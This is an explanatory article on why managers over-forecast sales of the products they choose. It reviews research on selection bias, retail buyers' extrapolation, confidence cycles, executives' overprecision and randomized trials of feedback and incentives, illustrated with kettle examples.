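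Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova found that people overestimated their chosen option more when the true values were close together, when they were less certain of the values, and when they had more options. All three conditions are common when a company chooses a new product. By the last meeting, it has usually discarded the weak candidates, so the remaining ones are close in value. Their values are uncertain because none has a sales history, and there may be a dozen candidates.

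Feiler and Tong gave some participants information that was harder to interpret but no less informative to a perfect statistician. Those participants' forecasts were noisier, and they overestimated sales of the products they chose by more. For example, if a manager chooses the highest of five forecasts for products that would all sell equally well, increasing the standard deviation of her errors from 200 units to 300 raises her average over-forecast from about 233 units to 349. A company could reduce this error by presenting the test results for every candidate in the same simple format, as long as the format leaves out nothing useful.

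Gelman noted that picking the option with the highest forecast can still be sound. According to the Tuck School of Business, Feiler advises choosing the product that looks best and then lowering expectations for it.

### When a random choice earns more

Feiler and Tong also found that, under certain conditions, people can earn more by launching a product at random than by choosing one themselves. Their forecast for a random product is unbiased, so they don't systematically make too many units, but they give up what they know about which product is better. Whether random choice earns more depends on how much the products differ and what unsold stock costs.

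Suppose a kettle costs $15 to make and sells for $20, and the company has to throw away any it can't sell. Every unsold kettle loses the company $15, while every missed sale loses it $5. A manager forecasts sales of two models, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 200 units. One model would sell 1,000 units and the other might sell more. She launches one and makes as many as she forecast.

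| Extra units the better model would sell | Chance that the manager picks the better model | Average profit if she picks | Average profit if a coin toss picks | Average profit if she picks and cuts the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | $2,840 | $3,400 | $3,690 |
| 200 | 76% | $3,730 | $3,900 | $4,320 |
| 400 | 92% | $5,040 | $4,400 | $5,270 |

In the middle row, the manager picks the better model about three times out of four and still earns less than she would by tossing a coin. If the better model would sell 400 more units, her judgment is worth more than the unsold stock costs. In the last column, she picks the model with the higher forecast and then subtracts her average over-forecast (113, 88 or 42 units, depending on the row). This does better than either alternative in all three rows, but she needs a record of past forecasts to know how much to subtract.

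The comparison depends heavily on costs. If a missed sale cost the company $15 and an unsold kettle only $5, the manager would earn more by picking for herself in all three rows, even without cutting the forecast. With the original costs, she should make fewer kettles than she expects to sell even if her forecast is unbiased. Random choice is therefore more useful as a warning of how much money an over-forecast can lose when leftover stock is expensive than as a way to run a company.

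### Retail buyers and first-week sales

Professional buyers make a related mistake when they forecast from early sales. Cox and Summers (1987), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Intuitive Projection of Retail Sales*, studied department store buyers, who may have to reorder clothes after only a week or two on sale. In their example, a shop stocks ten similar styles of shirt, and one takes 24% of the first week's sales. Customers probably like that style better than the average one, but its sales may also be partly due to luck, such as who happened to visit the shop that week. Because the luck is unlikely to last, the style's share will probably fall in the second week, though not all the way to the average of 10%.

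Cox and Summers predict a style's later share with the formula

predicted share = 1/n + r × (first-week share − 1/n),

where n is the number of styles and r is the correlation between first-week sales and sales in the week the buyer is forecasting. If r is 1, first-week sales are a perfect guide and the prediction doesn't change. If r is 0, they are no guide at all and the prediction is the average. In past sales of comparable clothes and accessories, r averaged .57 for the second week, .49 for the third and .48 for the fourth. With the second-week figure, the shirt's predicted share is 10 + 0.57 × 14, or about 18%.

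The buyers made much smaller adjustments. Cox and Summers gave 31 buyers the first week's sales of 12 handbag styles and asked them to forecast the next three weeks. For the second week, the buyers moved their forecasts only about 5% of the way towards the average, when past sales suggested moving them 43%. For the fourth week, they moved them about 20% of the way instead of 52%. A buyer who made the same 5% adjustment for the shirt would forecast a second-week share of about 23%, which is 29% higher than the formula's answer.

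Cox and Summers also recorded the buyers thinking aloud. More than a third assumed that a style would sell the same percentage of its remaining stock each week, and about a quarter assumed it would sell the same number of units each week. A few expected the fastest sellers to pull further ahead. Only two of the 31 suggested that an unusually good or bad first week might have been partly luck.

The same buyers would forecast too low for the slowest sellers, so this isn't optimism. But a buyer is more likely to reorder a shirt that sold well than one that sold badly, so the forecasts that cost the shop money will mostly be too high. As with choosing a product, errors that average zero across all styles are too high on average for the styles the buyer acts on.

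In a second study, Cox and Summers compared the formula's forecasts with those of ten other buyers, using real sales of 12 styles of blouse. The buyers missed a style's actual share of sales by an average of 5.5 percentage points. Four versions of the formula, each using a different estimate of r, missed by 4.6 to 5.0 points, a reduction of 9% to 16%. Three of the four were more accurate over the three weeks than any of the ten buyers. Both methods' errors were large relative to the average style's share of sales, which was only 8.3%.

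The least accurate version took its values of r from a single line of blouses sold the year before. That line had an unusually high correlation of .95 between first-week and second-week sales, so the formula hardly adjusted the second-week forecasts, which were less accurate than the buyers'. A shop should therefore average r over many past lines. The formula is a practical way to shrink a winning product's forecast towards the average, and a shop that sells hundreds of styles has the records to work out how far to shrink it. Cox and Summers tested it against buyers on only one line of blouses, so the improvement may be larger or smaller for other lines.

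These buyers' forecasts cast some doubt on how much people learn from outcome feedback. The buyers see new sales figures every week, far more feedback than a manager with three launches a year gets, yet most still expected a lucky start to continue. Cox and Summers didn't find out whether the buyers normally wrote down their forecasts and checked them later. A buyer who doesn't may see sales of a popular shirt fall and blame the weather, without realising that popular shirts usually do worse in their second week.

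### How confidence grows while a manager considers one product

People can also become too sure of a product without comparing it to any others. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) analysed answers from 68 members of entrepreneurs' networks in Korea and the United States. Each entrepreneur read an introduction to a hypothetical business, either a laundry additive or a surface material for wooden furniture, followed by one page each on distribution, market size, production and promotion. The researchers had tested and revised these four pages until each gave about as much reason to accept the venture as to reject it. After each page, the entrepreneurs rated how attractive that page made the venture and how likely they were to commit to the venture.

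Entrepreneurs tended to read the neutral pages as support for whichever decision they already favoured. This bias in their ratings averaged 35% of the maximum possible. Their confidence rose from 31 to 53 during the decision, on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 100 (certainty). Boyle and colleagues describe a cycle in which confidence distorts how people read new information, and the distorted reading then adds to their confidence. The entrepreneurs' impressions of their own bias were unrelated to their actual bias, so just warning managers about it is unlikely to help.

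Some of the rise in confidence may have been reasonable, because the entrepreneurs were predicting their own decision. As they read each page, they had less left to read that could change their minds. A manager who leans towards launching a kettle should become surer that she will launch it as she gets closer to deciding, even if her opinion of the kettle stays the same.

The stronger evidence for the cycle is that entrepreneurs who distorted the information on the pages more also gained more confidence. But this is only a correlation, and distortion explains about 7% to 10% of the variation in confidence gains. The answers were also rather erratic. After Boyle and colleagues excluded 31 people, including some who found the venture unrealistic, 20 of the remaining 68 made a final decision that didn't match the preference they had just stated.

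The cycle can lead to unjustified pessimism as easily as optimism. Among the 44 people whose answers were consistent, those who rejected the venture ended up about as confident as those who accepted it, with averages of 80 and 84. First impressions seem to have mattered most to those who accepted. After the introduction alone, 27 of these 29 were already leaning towards it. If managers at work behave the same way, the person who writes the opening paragraph of a proposal has a lot of influence over whether the company launches the product.

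Boyle and colleagues review two ways to interrupt the cycle, both of which have reduced distortion in other experiments. One is to give people all the information at once, so that they don't form a preference partway through and interpret the rest in light of it. A company could do this by holding back the customer survey until the retailers' comments and the cost estimates are also ready. The other is to have people judge what each piece of information is worth before they use it in the decision. For example, before the survey, a manager could decide what share of people would have to say they'd buy the kettle for the result to count as good news.

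Marketing courses teach managers to ask whether a product would meet customers' needs. In *Harmful Effects of Mental Imagery and Customer Orientation During New Product Screening*, DeRosia and Elder (2019) found that managers who consider this question often picture customers using the product, which makes them too optimistic, even about a flawed product that wouldn't meet those needs. Managers who were trying especially hard to be accurate were more susceptible to this effect, and their evaluations were less accurate as a result.

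A likely reason is that the imagined scene begins after the purchase. A manager who imagines someone making tea with her kettle has already assumed that the person bought it, and hasn't imagined the shoppers who never noticed it or chose a cheaper one. Bolton's students may have made a similar error when they imagined electric cars succeeding.

DeRosia and Elder found that managers could consider customers' needs without becoming too optimistic if they used a more analytical technique, in which they assess the product using theory. The American Marketing Association's *One Thing to Avoid During New Product Screening* similarly advises managers to think about what customers need and how the product would provide it, but without visualising customers using it. For a kettle, a manager might list how fast people want water to boil, how much noise they will put up with and what they pay now, and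 compare each with the kettle's specifications.

### Asking someone else for a forecast

A second forecaster can help because she didn't choose the product. Feiler and Tong found that a second independent forecast of the chosen product significantly reduced over-forecasting, even when both people had the same information. How much she helps depends on how much of the error came from the manager's own reading of the information.

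Suppose a manager's forecast errors have a standard deviation of 200 units. Errors in the market research have a standard deviation of 120, and errors in her own reading of it have a standard deviation of 160. (Independent errors combine by their squares, and 120² + 160² = 200².) She forecasts sales of five products that would sell equally well and chooses the one with the highest forecast. On average, that forecast will be 233 units too high. A colleague who reads the same research shares only the errors in the research, which make up 36% of the total variance. The colleague's forecast for the chosen product will therefore be too high by 36% of 233, or about 84 units, on average. The average of the two forecasts will be about 158 units too high.

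Asking more colleagues has limited benefits. If the manager averages her forecast with those of four colleagues, the over-forecast falls to about 114 units. However many she asks, it can't fall below 84, because they all rely on the same research, which happened to overrate the chosen product. To remove the rest, the company needs evidence collected after the choice, such as another customer survey. If that survey is unbiased, a forecast based only on its results will be right on average, because its errors could not have influenced which product the company chose.

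The second forecast is useful only if it is independent. A colleague who sees the manager's figure of 13,000 first will probably stay fairly close to it. She should get the same research and the planned price, but not the manager's forecast, and preferably she shouldn't know that the product has already won. She needs the price because the paint students' prices accounted for part of their over-forecasting. If she assumes a price of $30 and the company charges $33, her forecast may be too high for a reason that averaging can't fix.

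A colleague can also help while the manager is still making up her mind. Boyle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups of four business students had to agree on one of two options. While members were split between the options, the groups showed no significant distortion of new information, and their confidence stayed very low. With someone to defend each option, the group couldn't easily read a neutral fact as support for the favourite.

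People who have been arguing about a product can no longer forecast its sales independently. A company could get some of the benefits of both independent forecasts and open disagreement by collecting everyone's forecasts in writing before the meeting, then asking the people with the highest and lowest figures to explain them. The written forecasts would also show whether people disagree. If everyone at the meeting already favours the same product, the company will need to invite someone who prefers a different one.

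## Records of managers' real forecasts

From 1989 to 1993, analysts at the Canadian Innovation Centre in Waterloo, Ontario, graded new-product ideas for inventors who wanted to know whether to continue with them. Researchers later telephoned the inventors to ask whether they had ever started selling the product. *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) compared the answers for 559 ideas with the analysts' grades. Of these ideas, 60 (11%) had reached the market.

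Unlike most companies' records, these also show what happened to ideas with poor grades, because the inventors could ignore the analysts' advice and some did.

### Good rankings of new-product ideas

An analyst spent five to seven hours on each idea and rated it on 37 attributes, including its likely profitability, the competition it faced and how easily customers could learn to use it. The analyst then chose an overall grade by judgment rather than formula and presented the grade to colleagues, who could criticise it. An idea with even one critical flaw usually got a D or an E.

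| Grade | Advice | Ideas, 1989–93 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Develop it | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B | May go ahead, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C | Go ahead, but expect modest returns | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D | Doubtful, so don't develop it further | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E | Stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |

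In the first period, the grades put the ideas in the right order. If a C or better counts as a prediction of success, the analysts correctly predicted the outcomes of 79% of the ideas. A statistical model using four of the attributes was correct for 81% of them, but for only 66% of the later ideas, compared with 81% for the analysts. Predicting failure every time would have been correct for 89% of the first set, but it would not have helped the inventors decide which ideas to pursue.

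The grades may look a little more accurate than they were, because a good grade could encourage an inventor to persist, but Åstebro and Koehler cite an earlier analysis that found this effect to be small. Reaching the market is also a low standard of success. Among the ideas that reached it, the median return on investment was 26% for those with an A or B, −13% for those with a C and −29% for those with a D.

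### How neglecting the base rate makes forecasts too high

Of the 148 ideas that the analysts graded C or better, 103 never reached the market. The analysts could still have ranked the ideas well, because so few ideas succeeded. They gave a C or better to 75% of the ideas that succeeded and only 21% of those that failed. But failures outnumbered successes by more than eight to one, so the favourable grades went to 103 failures and 45 successes, a success rate of 30%. If half of all ideas had succeeded, the same grading rates would have produced a success rate of 78% among the ideas with a favourable grade.

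An analyst who looks only at the merits of an idea can easily miss this. The centre kept a large library of past reviews, but analysts used it to find a few ideas similar to the one they were reviewing, not to work out how often ideas succeeded. They learned about outcomes mainly from newspaper articles they happened to find. The centre first received figures on its overall success rate in 1997.

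The analysts gave grades rather than probabilities, so Åstebro and Koehler inferred how likely the analysts thought each idea was to succeed. They built a model that used an idea's attributes to estimate the chance that the analysts would give it a C or better, and treated that chance as the analysts' own probability that the idea would reach the market. By this measure, the analysts' probabilities were too high, and they differed more between strong and weak ideas than the actual success rates did.

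The second error is trusting weak evidence too much. If the attributes are only a rough guide to success, a forecast should stay fairly close to the base rate, even for an idea that looks excellent. Åstebro and Koehler tested for this error by comparing 201 ideas that had especially uncertain prospects to the other 358. About 4% of the uncertain ideas reached the market, compared with about 15% of the rest. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.37, but only 0.037 fits the total of 60 successes.) The analysts' inferred probabilities were lower for the uncertain ideas, but not low enough.

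How optimistic the analysts seem depends largely on what a C meant. The inferred probabilities average 26%, the share of ideas graded C or better, which is well above the actual success rate of 11%. If only an A or B counted as a prediction of success, the average would be 12%, almost exactly the actual rate. A C advised the inventor to go ahead only with a limited, part-time effort, which an analyst can recommend without thinking success likely. Before seeing the figures, the senior analyst had said that the centre expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed commercially. The records therefore show that ideas with favourable grades often failed, but they are weaker evidence that the analysts expected those ideas to succeed.

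Åstebro and Koehler's proposed correction works in either case. A company can leave the grading to its experts and use a table of past results, like the one above, to turn each grade into a probability. An inventor whose idea got a C would then learn that about 20% of such ideas reach the market. If the centre had applied the 1989–93 percentages to the next 465 ideas, it would have predicted about 33 successes, slightly fewer than the actual 40.

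The table would have been least reliable for ideas graded A. Only 28 ideas earned an A in the first period, so the true success rate for that grade could have been from about 50% to 85%. In the second period, the analysts gave two ideas an A, and neither reached the market. A company with few launches should use broader categories, such as "promising" and "doubtful", and update the table as results come in.

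### Executives' ranges for the stock market

Financial executives have given researchers a much larger set of forecasts with stated probabilities. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) analysed 40 quarterly surveys from 2001 to 2011, mostly of chief financial officers at American companies. The executives forecast the return on the S&P 500 share index over the next year. They also gave a low figure that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The actual return fell within these 80% intervals only 36% of the time, so overprecision was 44 percentage points.

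The intervals were roughly centred but too narrow. Returns fell below them 31% of the time and above them 33%. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the surveys to 2017 and found a hit rate of 31.5% over the whole period and 24% since 2011. The executives' forecasts and the actual returns both averaged 5%. Their intervals were 14.3 percentage points wide on average, but annual returns had a standard deviation of about 17 points. An interval of that width around an unbiased forecast would contain a normally distributed return about 32% of the time, so the narrow width alone can explain the low hit rate.

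Small samples can't fully explain ranges this narrow. In Tong and Feiler's model, even someone who imagines only two possible outcomes would give 80% intervals that contain the actual result about 41% of the time. The executives could also have looked up how much the market had varied. From 1950 to 2011, the middle 80% of annual returns covered about 42 percentage points, and only 3.4% of the executives' intervals in the first study were wider than that.

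Executives in the same survey were all predicting the same return, so their misses were not independent. None of the 280 executives surveyed in the first quarter of 2008 gave a range that included the crash that followed. After allowing for the overlap between surveys, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the executives' hit rate at about 8 points. The 36% hit rate is still much too far below 80% to be explained by bad luck.

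Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives who received the survey answered it, although the researchers found no sign that overprecise executives were more likely to answer. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the result either. In one survey, the researchers asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. Executives whose answers were further from the correct figure of 20 did not give significantly narrower ranges.

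Ben-David and colleagues asked executives about the stock market because they could all forecast the same number, and private information matters less there than it does for a company's own results. When forecasting her own company's sales, an executive may know about orders that outsiders haven't heard of, and she can cut prices or advertise more if sales are slow. Both could justify a narrower range. But she also has a personal stake in the sales, and a new product has no 60-year record like the stock market's. The executives' hit rate therefore can't be used as an estimate of a marketing department's.

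One survey did ask about the executives' own companies. Their 80% intervals for the return on investments their companies were making that year implied a standard deviation of only 5.3%, compared with 36.5% for the return on invested capital at public companies. The comparison is rough, because the researchers couldn't observe how the investments turned out. But executives who gave narrower ranges for the stock market also tended to give narrower ranges for their own projects, which suggests that overprecision about one carries over to the other.

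Companies whose executives were more overprecise invested slightly more. Investment averaged 8.7% of assets, and was 0.6 percentage points higher when overprecision about ten-year returns was one standard deviation higher. Overprecision may have led to the extra investment, or companies that wanted to expand may have preferred confident executives. Investment also rose after such executives took office, but that fits both explanations.

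### What executives do after a miss

Many executives answered the survey repeatedly, so Boutros and colleagues could see how their intervals changed after they learned the actual return. Executives whose interval had missed the return widened their next one by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 12.3. An interval based on past returns would have been about 40 points wide, and at 2 points per miss, an executive would need 14 misses to reach that width.

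In practice she might never get there, because executives narrowed their intervals by about 5.6 points after a hit. At a hit rate of about 30%, ten forecasts include seven misses and three hits. The misses would widen her intervals by 14 points in total, and the hits would narrow them by about 17. Executives also widened their intervals less as misses accumulated, by about 3 points after the first miss and not at all by the ninth. Those who were most overprecise at the start responded least.

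Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model in which executives learn from each return but start out too sure that returns vary little. One surprising return therefore changes that belief only slightly, and each further year makes them surer of whatever they believe.

Some of the widening after a miss may be due to chance rather than learning. Suppose an executive never learns, and each year she is equally likely to give a range 8 points wide or 20 points wide, both centred on an unbiased forecast. If returns have a standard deviation of 17 points, the narrow range will contain the return about 19% of the time and the wide one about 44%. Her misses will therefore come more often from narrow ranges and her hits from wide ones, so her next range will on average be 1.1 points wider after a miss and 2.5 points narrower after a hit. Chance alone would then produce the same pattern as in the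 surveys, at about half the size.

Executives surprised by a low return mostly moved the bottom of their range, and those surprised by a high return mostly moved the top. This looks more like learning, but chance could also contribute, since a bottom figure that was unusually high one year will tend to be lower the next. If chance explains part of the change, the executives learned even less from their misses than the 2 points suggest.

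These surveys are better evidence on outcome feedback than on calibration feedback. Any executive could look up the market's return, but to judge their own calibration, they would also have needed to remember the range they gave a year earlier, and hindsight bias could have distorted that memory.

### Store managers who knew their rank

The managers that Huffman and colleagues studied could easily find out how they had done. Each ran a shop in a chain of food and drink stores, and every quarter the company ranked them on profit, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's review. The median bonus was worth 22% of base pay for the quarter. After each quarter, every manager received the complete ranking in a table and discussed it with a superior.

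Late in 2015, the researchers asked managers to predict which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in. They promised the managers confidentiality, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. Of 212 managers, 47% predicted a better fifth than they achieved and 17% a worse one.

This imbalance alone doesn't prove that the managers were overconfident. Suppose 95% of managers correctly believe that they have a 21% chance of finishing in the top fifth and slightly less than a 20% chance of finishing in each of the others. The remaining 5% know that they have only a 1% chance of reaching the top fifth. The average chance is exactly 20%, as it must be, but 95% of managers would be right to name the top fifth as their most likely result, even though most of them would finish lower.

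Huffman and colleagues therefore compared each manager's prediction with the fifth in which that manager was most likely to finish, according to a model based on results from the eight previous quarters. Of the 77 managers with a long enough record, 48% predicted a better result than the model did and 21% a worse one. In a simpler comparison, with the fifth in which each manager had finished most often, the figures were 43% and 25%.

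The error did not shrink with experience. Managers with at least two years in the job predicted the correct fifth 35% of the time, compared with 36% for newer managers. The two groups are different people, so the comparison could mislead if the best forecasters tended to leave. The researchers found no significant link between overconfidence and leaving, which makes this less likely.

About two months after managers received their rank for a quarter, the researchers offered them $1.50 to recall it to within ten places. Of the managers, 56% remembered a better rank than they had achieved and 24% remembered a worse one. The best performers remembered accurately, which shows that the question was not too hard. Lower-ranked managers made more mistakes, mostly in their own favour, and not just because those at the very bottom had no lower rank to name.

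Managers who remembered a better result also predicted a better one, even when their actual results were the same. Their predictions followed the remembered result more closely than the real one. This fits the motivated belief account, but the cause remains uncertain. A flattering memory may lead to a high prediction, or a wish to think well of oneself may produce both the memory and the prediction. Showing a manager her past results just before she makes a forecast should help if memory is the cause, but if the wish is the cause, she may find another reason to be hopeful.

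Huffman and colleagues measured overplacement, since the managers predicted their rank rather than their sales. A manager who forecasts her own shop's sales accurately can still overestimate her rank if she underestimates how well the other shops will do.

### Firms' forecasts of their own sales

Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, worked with a large American payments company to collect sales forecasts from more than 6,000 firms over five years, and paid the firms for accuracy. The forecasts were biased and overprecise, and their errors were partly predictable. These problems were worse in smaller firms. Economists who were asked to guess the results expected only about half as much inaccuracy and bias. The study also included randomized trials of ways to improve the forecasts.

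Innovation Growth Lab's *Business Growth* summarises an earlier version of the study, which covered 7,463 entrepreneurs. Only 13% of them could forecast their sales over the next three months to within 10%. Noise accounted for 92.7% of the average squared error and bias for the other 7.3%.

Suppose a company's root-mean-square error is 1,000 kettles, and 7.3% of its mean squared error comes from forecasting too high on average. The bias is then √0.073 × 1,000, or about 270 kettles. Correcting it perfectly would reduce the error only to √0.927 × 1,000, or about 963 kettles. Individual forecasts would be little more accurate, but the company would no longer order 270 kettles too many on average. An overall figure can also hide steady biases in individual firms. If one firm always forecasts 20% too high and another 20% too low, their errors cancel in the average, but each firm could correct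 its own.

*Do Firms' Sales Expectations Hit the Mark*, a recent Canadian study, offers more encouraging evidence about what firms know. It uses a Bank of Canada survey in which business leaders gave probabilities for different rates of sales growth over the next year. Firms that expected faster growth tended to grow faster. Firms that expressed more uncertainty also tended to make larger errors, so they had some idea of when their forecasts were less reliable.

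This is consistent with the American evidence of overprecision. Suppose one manager gives a range of 10% either side of her forecast and usually misses by 20%, while another gives a range of 20% either side and usually misses by 40%. The second manager is rightly less sure than the first, but both ranges are half as wide as they need to be to cover a usual miss. The analysts who assessed Canadian inventors' ideas had a similar problem, since they were good at ranking the ideas but less good at estimating each one's chance of success.

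### Forecasts raised on purpose

The executives had nothing to gain by giving a narrow range for the stock market. The store managers and American firms had money to gain from being right, and the store managers' employer never saw their answers. All three groups therefore probably believed their forecasts. A forecast in a launch proposal is harder to interpret, because a manager who forecasts sales of 13,000 kettles may believe it or may want the company to approve the launch.

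A company could separate deliberate from sincere overestimates by also asking the manager for a confidential forecast, with a reward for accuracy. Suppose that, over many launches, managers' official forecasts average 13,000 units, their confidential ones average 10,500 and sales average 10,000. Of the 3,000 units by which the official forecasts exceed sales, 2,500 are deliberate and 500 sincere. Training managers to judge products better could remove at most the 500. To remove the other 2,500, the company would have to change what managers gain from a high forecast. The method works only if managers believe their superiors will never see the confidential figure.

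A company that has no confidential forecasts can still check whether errors are larger where managers have more to gain. According to a research summary from the American Accounting Association, manufacturers' demand forecasts were more accurate when they broke them down into parts. This did not help with products in limited supply, where managers most wanted to inflate their forecasts. A sales team has reason to ask for more units than it needs if it expects to receive fewer than it asks for.

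That pattern points to deliberate inflation, but scarcity could also produce it without any inflation. If customers want 13,000 kettles and the company can make only 10,000, an accurate forecast of demand will be 30% higher than sales. To check the forecast, the company would need to count unfilled orders as well as sales.

Some forecasting errors come from expecting past results to continue, rather than from inflation or overconfidence. Huang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Managerial Overextrapolation*, studied the earnings forecasts that managers publish for investors. Managers overestimated how far past earnings would continue, even after the researchers allowed for overconfidence and attempts to manage investors' expectations. Cox and Summers's retail buyers made much the same mistake when they expected a good first week to continue.

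The incentive to persuade others can also make people sincerely overconfident. Huffman and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele in which people became more overconfident when they had a reason to impress others. A manager who spends a month arguing that the company will sell 13,000 kettles may end up believing it. Her confidential forecast would then also be 13,000, and the company would wrongly conclude that the incentive had no effect.

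### Forecasters who already had feedback or criticism

The store managers received detailed outcome feedback every quarter but were still overconfident. The Canadian analysts looked for critical flaws and faced their colleagues' criticism, but most of the ideas they favoured still failed. Both groups might have done worse without these practices. The records can't show how much either practice helped, because they include no similar store managers who went without the ranking table and no analysts who graded ideas without looking for flaws.

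A company that compares its forecasts before and after introducing a remedy has the same difficulty. Suppose its forecasts are usually about 20% too high, but one year a recession makes them 35% too high, and the company responds by giving every manager calibration feedback. The next year's error will probably be closer to 20% even if the feedback does nothing. If the company instead gives feedback to half of its managers, chosen at random, the recovery will help both halves about equally, so any difference between them beyond what chance would produce is due to the feedback.

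## Trials of feedback and counterfactual prompts at work

In August and September 2007, a large pharmaceutical company brought its sales forecasters to headquarters and told them how well they had been doing. There were 21 of them, each responsible for a different country. Every month they received a statistical program's sales forecast for each product, which they could change before submitting their own. Part of their bonus depended on accuracy. Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts’ SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, compared their forecasts before and after the meeting. (An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a specific product in a specific pack.)

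### Feedback to 21 pharmaceutical forecasters

Earlier research at the company had shown that the forecasters changed the program's figures too often, too much and usually upwards. Their own forecasts were no more accurate than the program's, and sometimes much less so. At the meeting, the company showed them statistics on their adjustments and on the accuracy of their forecasts, and explained how the program worked. Everyone got all three kinds of feedback together, so we can't tell from the results which kind mattered.

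The data cover 647 products, with 8,411 forecasts before the meeting and 1,941 after it.

| | September 2006 to September 2007 | October to December 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average adjustment to the program's forecast | +15.4% | +7.0% |
| Average size of adjustment, up or down | 27.5% | 20.2% |
| Forecasts adjusted upwards | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Forecasts left unchanged | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Forecasts less accurate than the program's | 50.2% | 48.3% |
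| Forecasters' average error minus the program's | +9.7 units | −69.9 units |

The forecasters acted on some of what they heard at the meeting, though they still changed more than 98% of the program's forecasts. Much of the drop in the average adjustment came from a few extreme cases. Forecasters at least doubled the program's figure 2.6% of the time before the meeting and 1.6% of the time afterwards. Before the meeting, one forecaster raised it by 92% on average. Increases of 25% to 100% did not become less common.

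Legerstee and Franses conclude that accuracy improved substantially, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that behaviour changed. The forecasters went from doing slightly worse than the program to doing better, with a p-value of .066 on a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test, which allows for change in either direction, would give about .13. When errors were measured as a share of each product's sales, the forecasters were still slightly less accurate than the program after the meeting, and their improvement could easily be due to chance. On that measure, 13 of the 21 forecasters improved. If each had been equally likely to get better or worse, 13 or more would have improved about 19% of the time.

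Forecasters who reduced their adjustments most also improved most compared with the program. This is partly arithmetic, since changing a forecast by 100 units can add at most 100 units to its error. The people whose large adjustments had added the most error therefore had the most to gain from making smaller ones. Advice to adjust less would hurt a forecaster whose large adjustments were usually right.

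Every forecaster attended the meeting, so there was no control group. Comparing the forecasters with the program helps, since both had to forecast the same months. But Legerstee and Franses compared the last three months of one year with 13 earlier months, and at some times of year forecasters may have more information that the program lacks, such as which hospitals are about to place large orders. Comparing October to December with the same months of 2006 would have partly addressed this problem. It is also unknown whether the changes lasted, because another company bought the firm in 2008 and many of the forecasters left.

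The study also provides little evidence about new products or confidence. It includes only products with sales in all 16 months, which excludes any launched during that time. The forecasters gave single figures without ranges or probabilities, so nobody could measure their calibration.

### Paying for accuracy, reviewing past sales and training

Bloom and colleagues ran four randomized trials, with control groups, among the American firms that forecast their sales for a payments company. The firms had a median of two employees and $72,000 in annual revenue, and the forecaster was usually the founder. Owners predicted how much revenue they would take through the payments company in the next three months, and could win a reward if they came within 10%. Only 18% of forecasts were that close. In one survey, owners put their chance of winning at 63% on average.

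In the first trial, the researchers asked half of the owners to open their account's dashboard and report their last three months of sales just before forecasting. In the second, they varied the reward from nothing to $400. In the third, some owners first practised forecasting for up to ten invented businesses. After each practice forecast, they saw a suggested answer that weighted the latest quarter's sales by one half and each of the three quarters before it by one sixth. In the fourth, owners described a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities just before making their forecast instead of just after.

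The table shows how each treatment changed the results. Average bias accounts for only about 3% of the squared error, and the rest is noise.

| Treatment | Average bias (points) | Squared error | Forecasts within 10% (points) | Outcomes outside the owner's range (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewing past sales | −3.7 | −14% | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| $400 reward instead of none | −7.6 | −6% | +3.6 | +2.0 |
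| Training | −0.9 | +10% | −1.4 | +1.3 |
| Scenarios before the forecast | +2.2 | +1% | −0.6 | +2.3 |

All four effects of reviewing past sales were statistically significant, as were the reward's effects on bias and on the share of forecasts within 10%. The other effects were not statistically significant.

Rewards made owners less optimistic but hardly reduced the scatter of their errors. Rewards above $200 removed nearly all of the average bias, and rewards of $25 to $50 removed more than half. Owners offered at least $300 spent about 110 seconds on the forecast, compared with 50 seconds for those offered nothing. Some of the optimism in unpaid forecasts may therefore be carelessness or a hope that the owner doesn't fully believe, and a company may not need to pay much for a more realistic figure. Rewards didn't improve the owners' ranges, but the researchers paid only for the accuracy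 of the single forecast.

Looking at past sales took the owners only about 45 seconds and reduced the noise in their forecasts. A 14% cut in squared error would reduce a typical miss of 1,000 kettles to about 926. The effect on bias is less certain. *Rationalizing entrepreneurs' forecasts* (Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher, 2022), an earlier version of the study with fewer surveys, found no effect on bias, and in the full data the reduction came mainly from smaller firms. The share of outcomes outside the owners' ranges fell from 41% to about 38%, but this may be because the ranges were better centred rather than wider, in which case the owners were no less sure of their forecasts.

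By the last exercise on the practice businesses, owners' answers were nearly twice as close to the suggested ones as on the first, but their next forecasts for their own firms were no better than those of untrained owners. Owners could have gained from a simple rule, since those who got no help would have come within 10% about two percentage points more often if they had repeated their last quarter's sales. As in the quiz experiments, where people improved only in familiar categories, people did not apply what they learned in one setting to another. The training did not cover confidence, so its failure is not evidence against calibration feedback.

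None of the treatments improved forecasts in the next survey, usually about six months later. Owners who had looked at the dashboard once had made better forecasts as a result, but the benefit disappeared when nobody asked them to look, even though they had free access to it throughout. A company that wants its managers to use past sales should therefore print them on the forecasting form every time. For a new kettle, the form could show the first-year sales of similar products.

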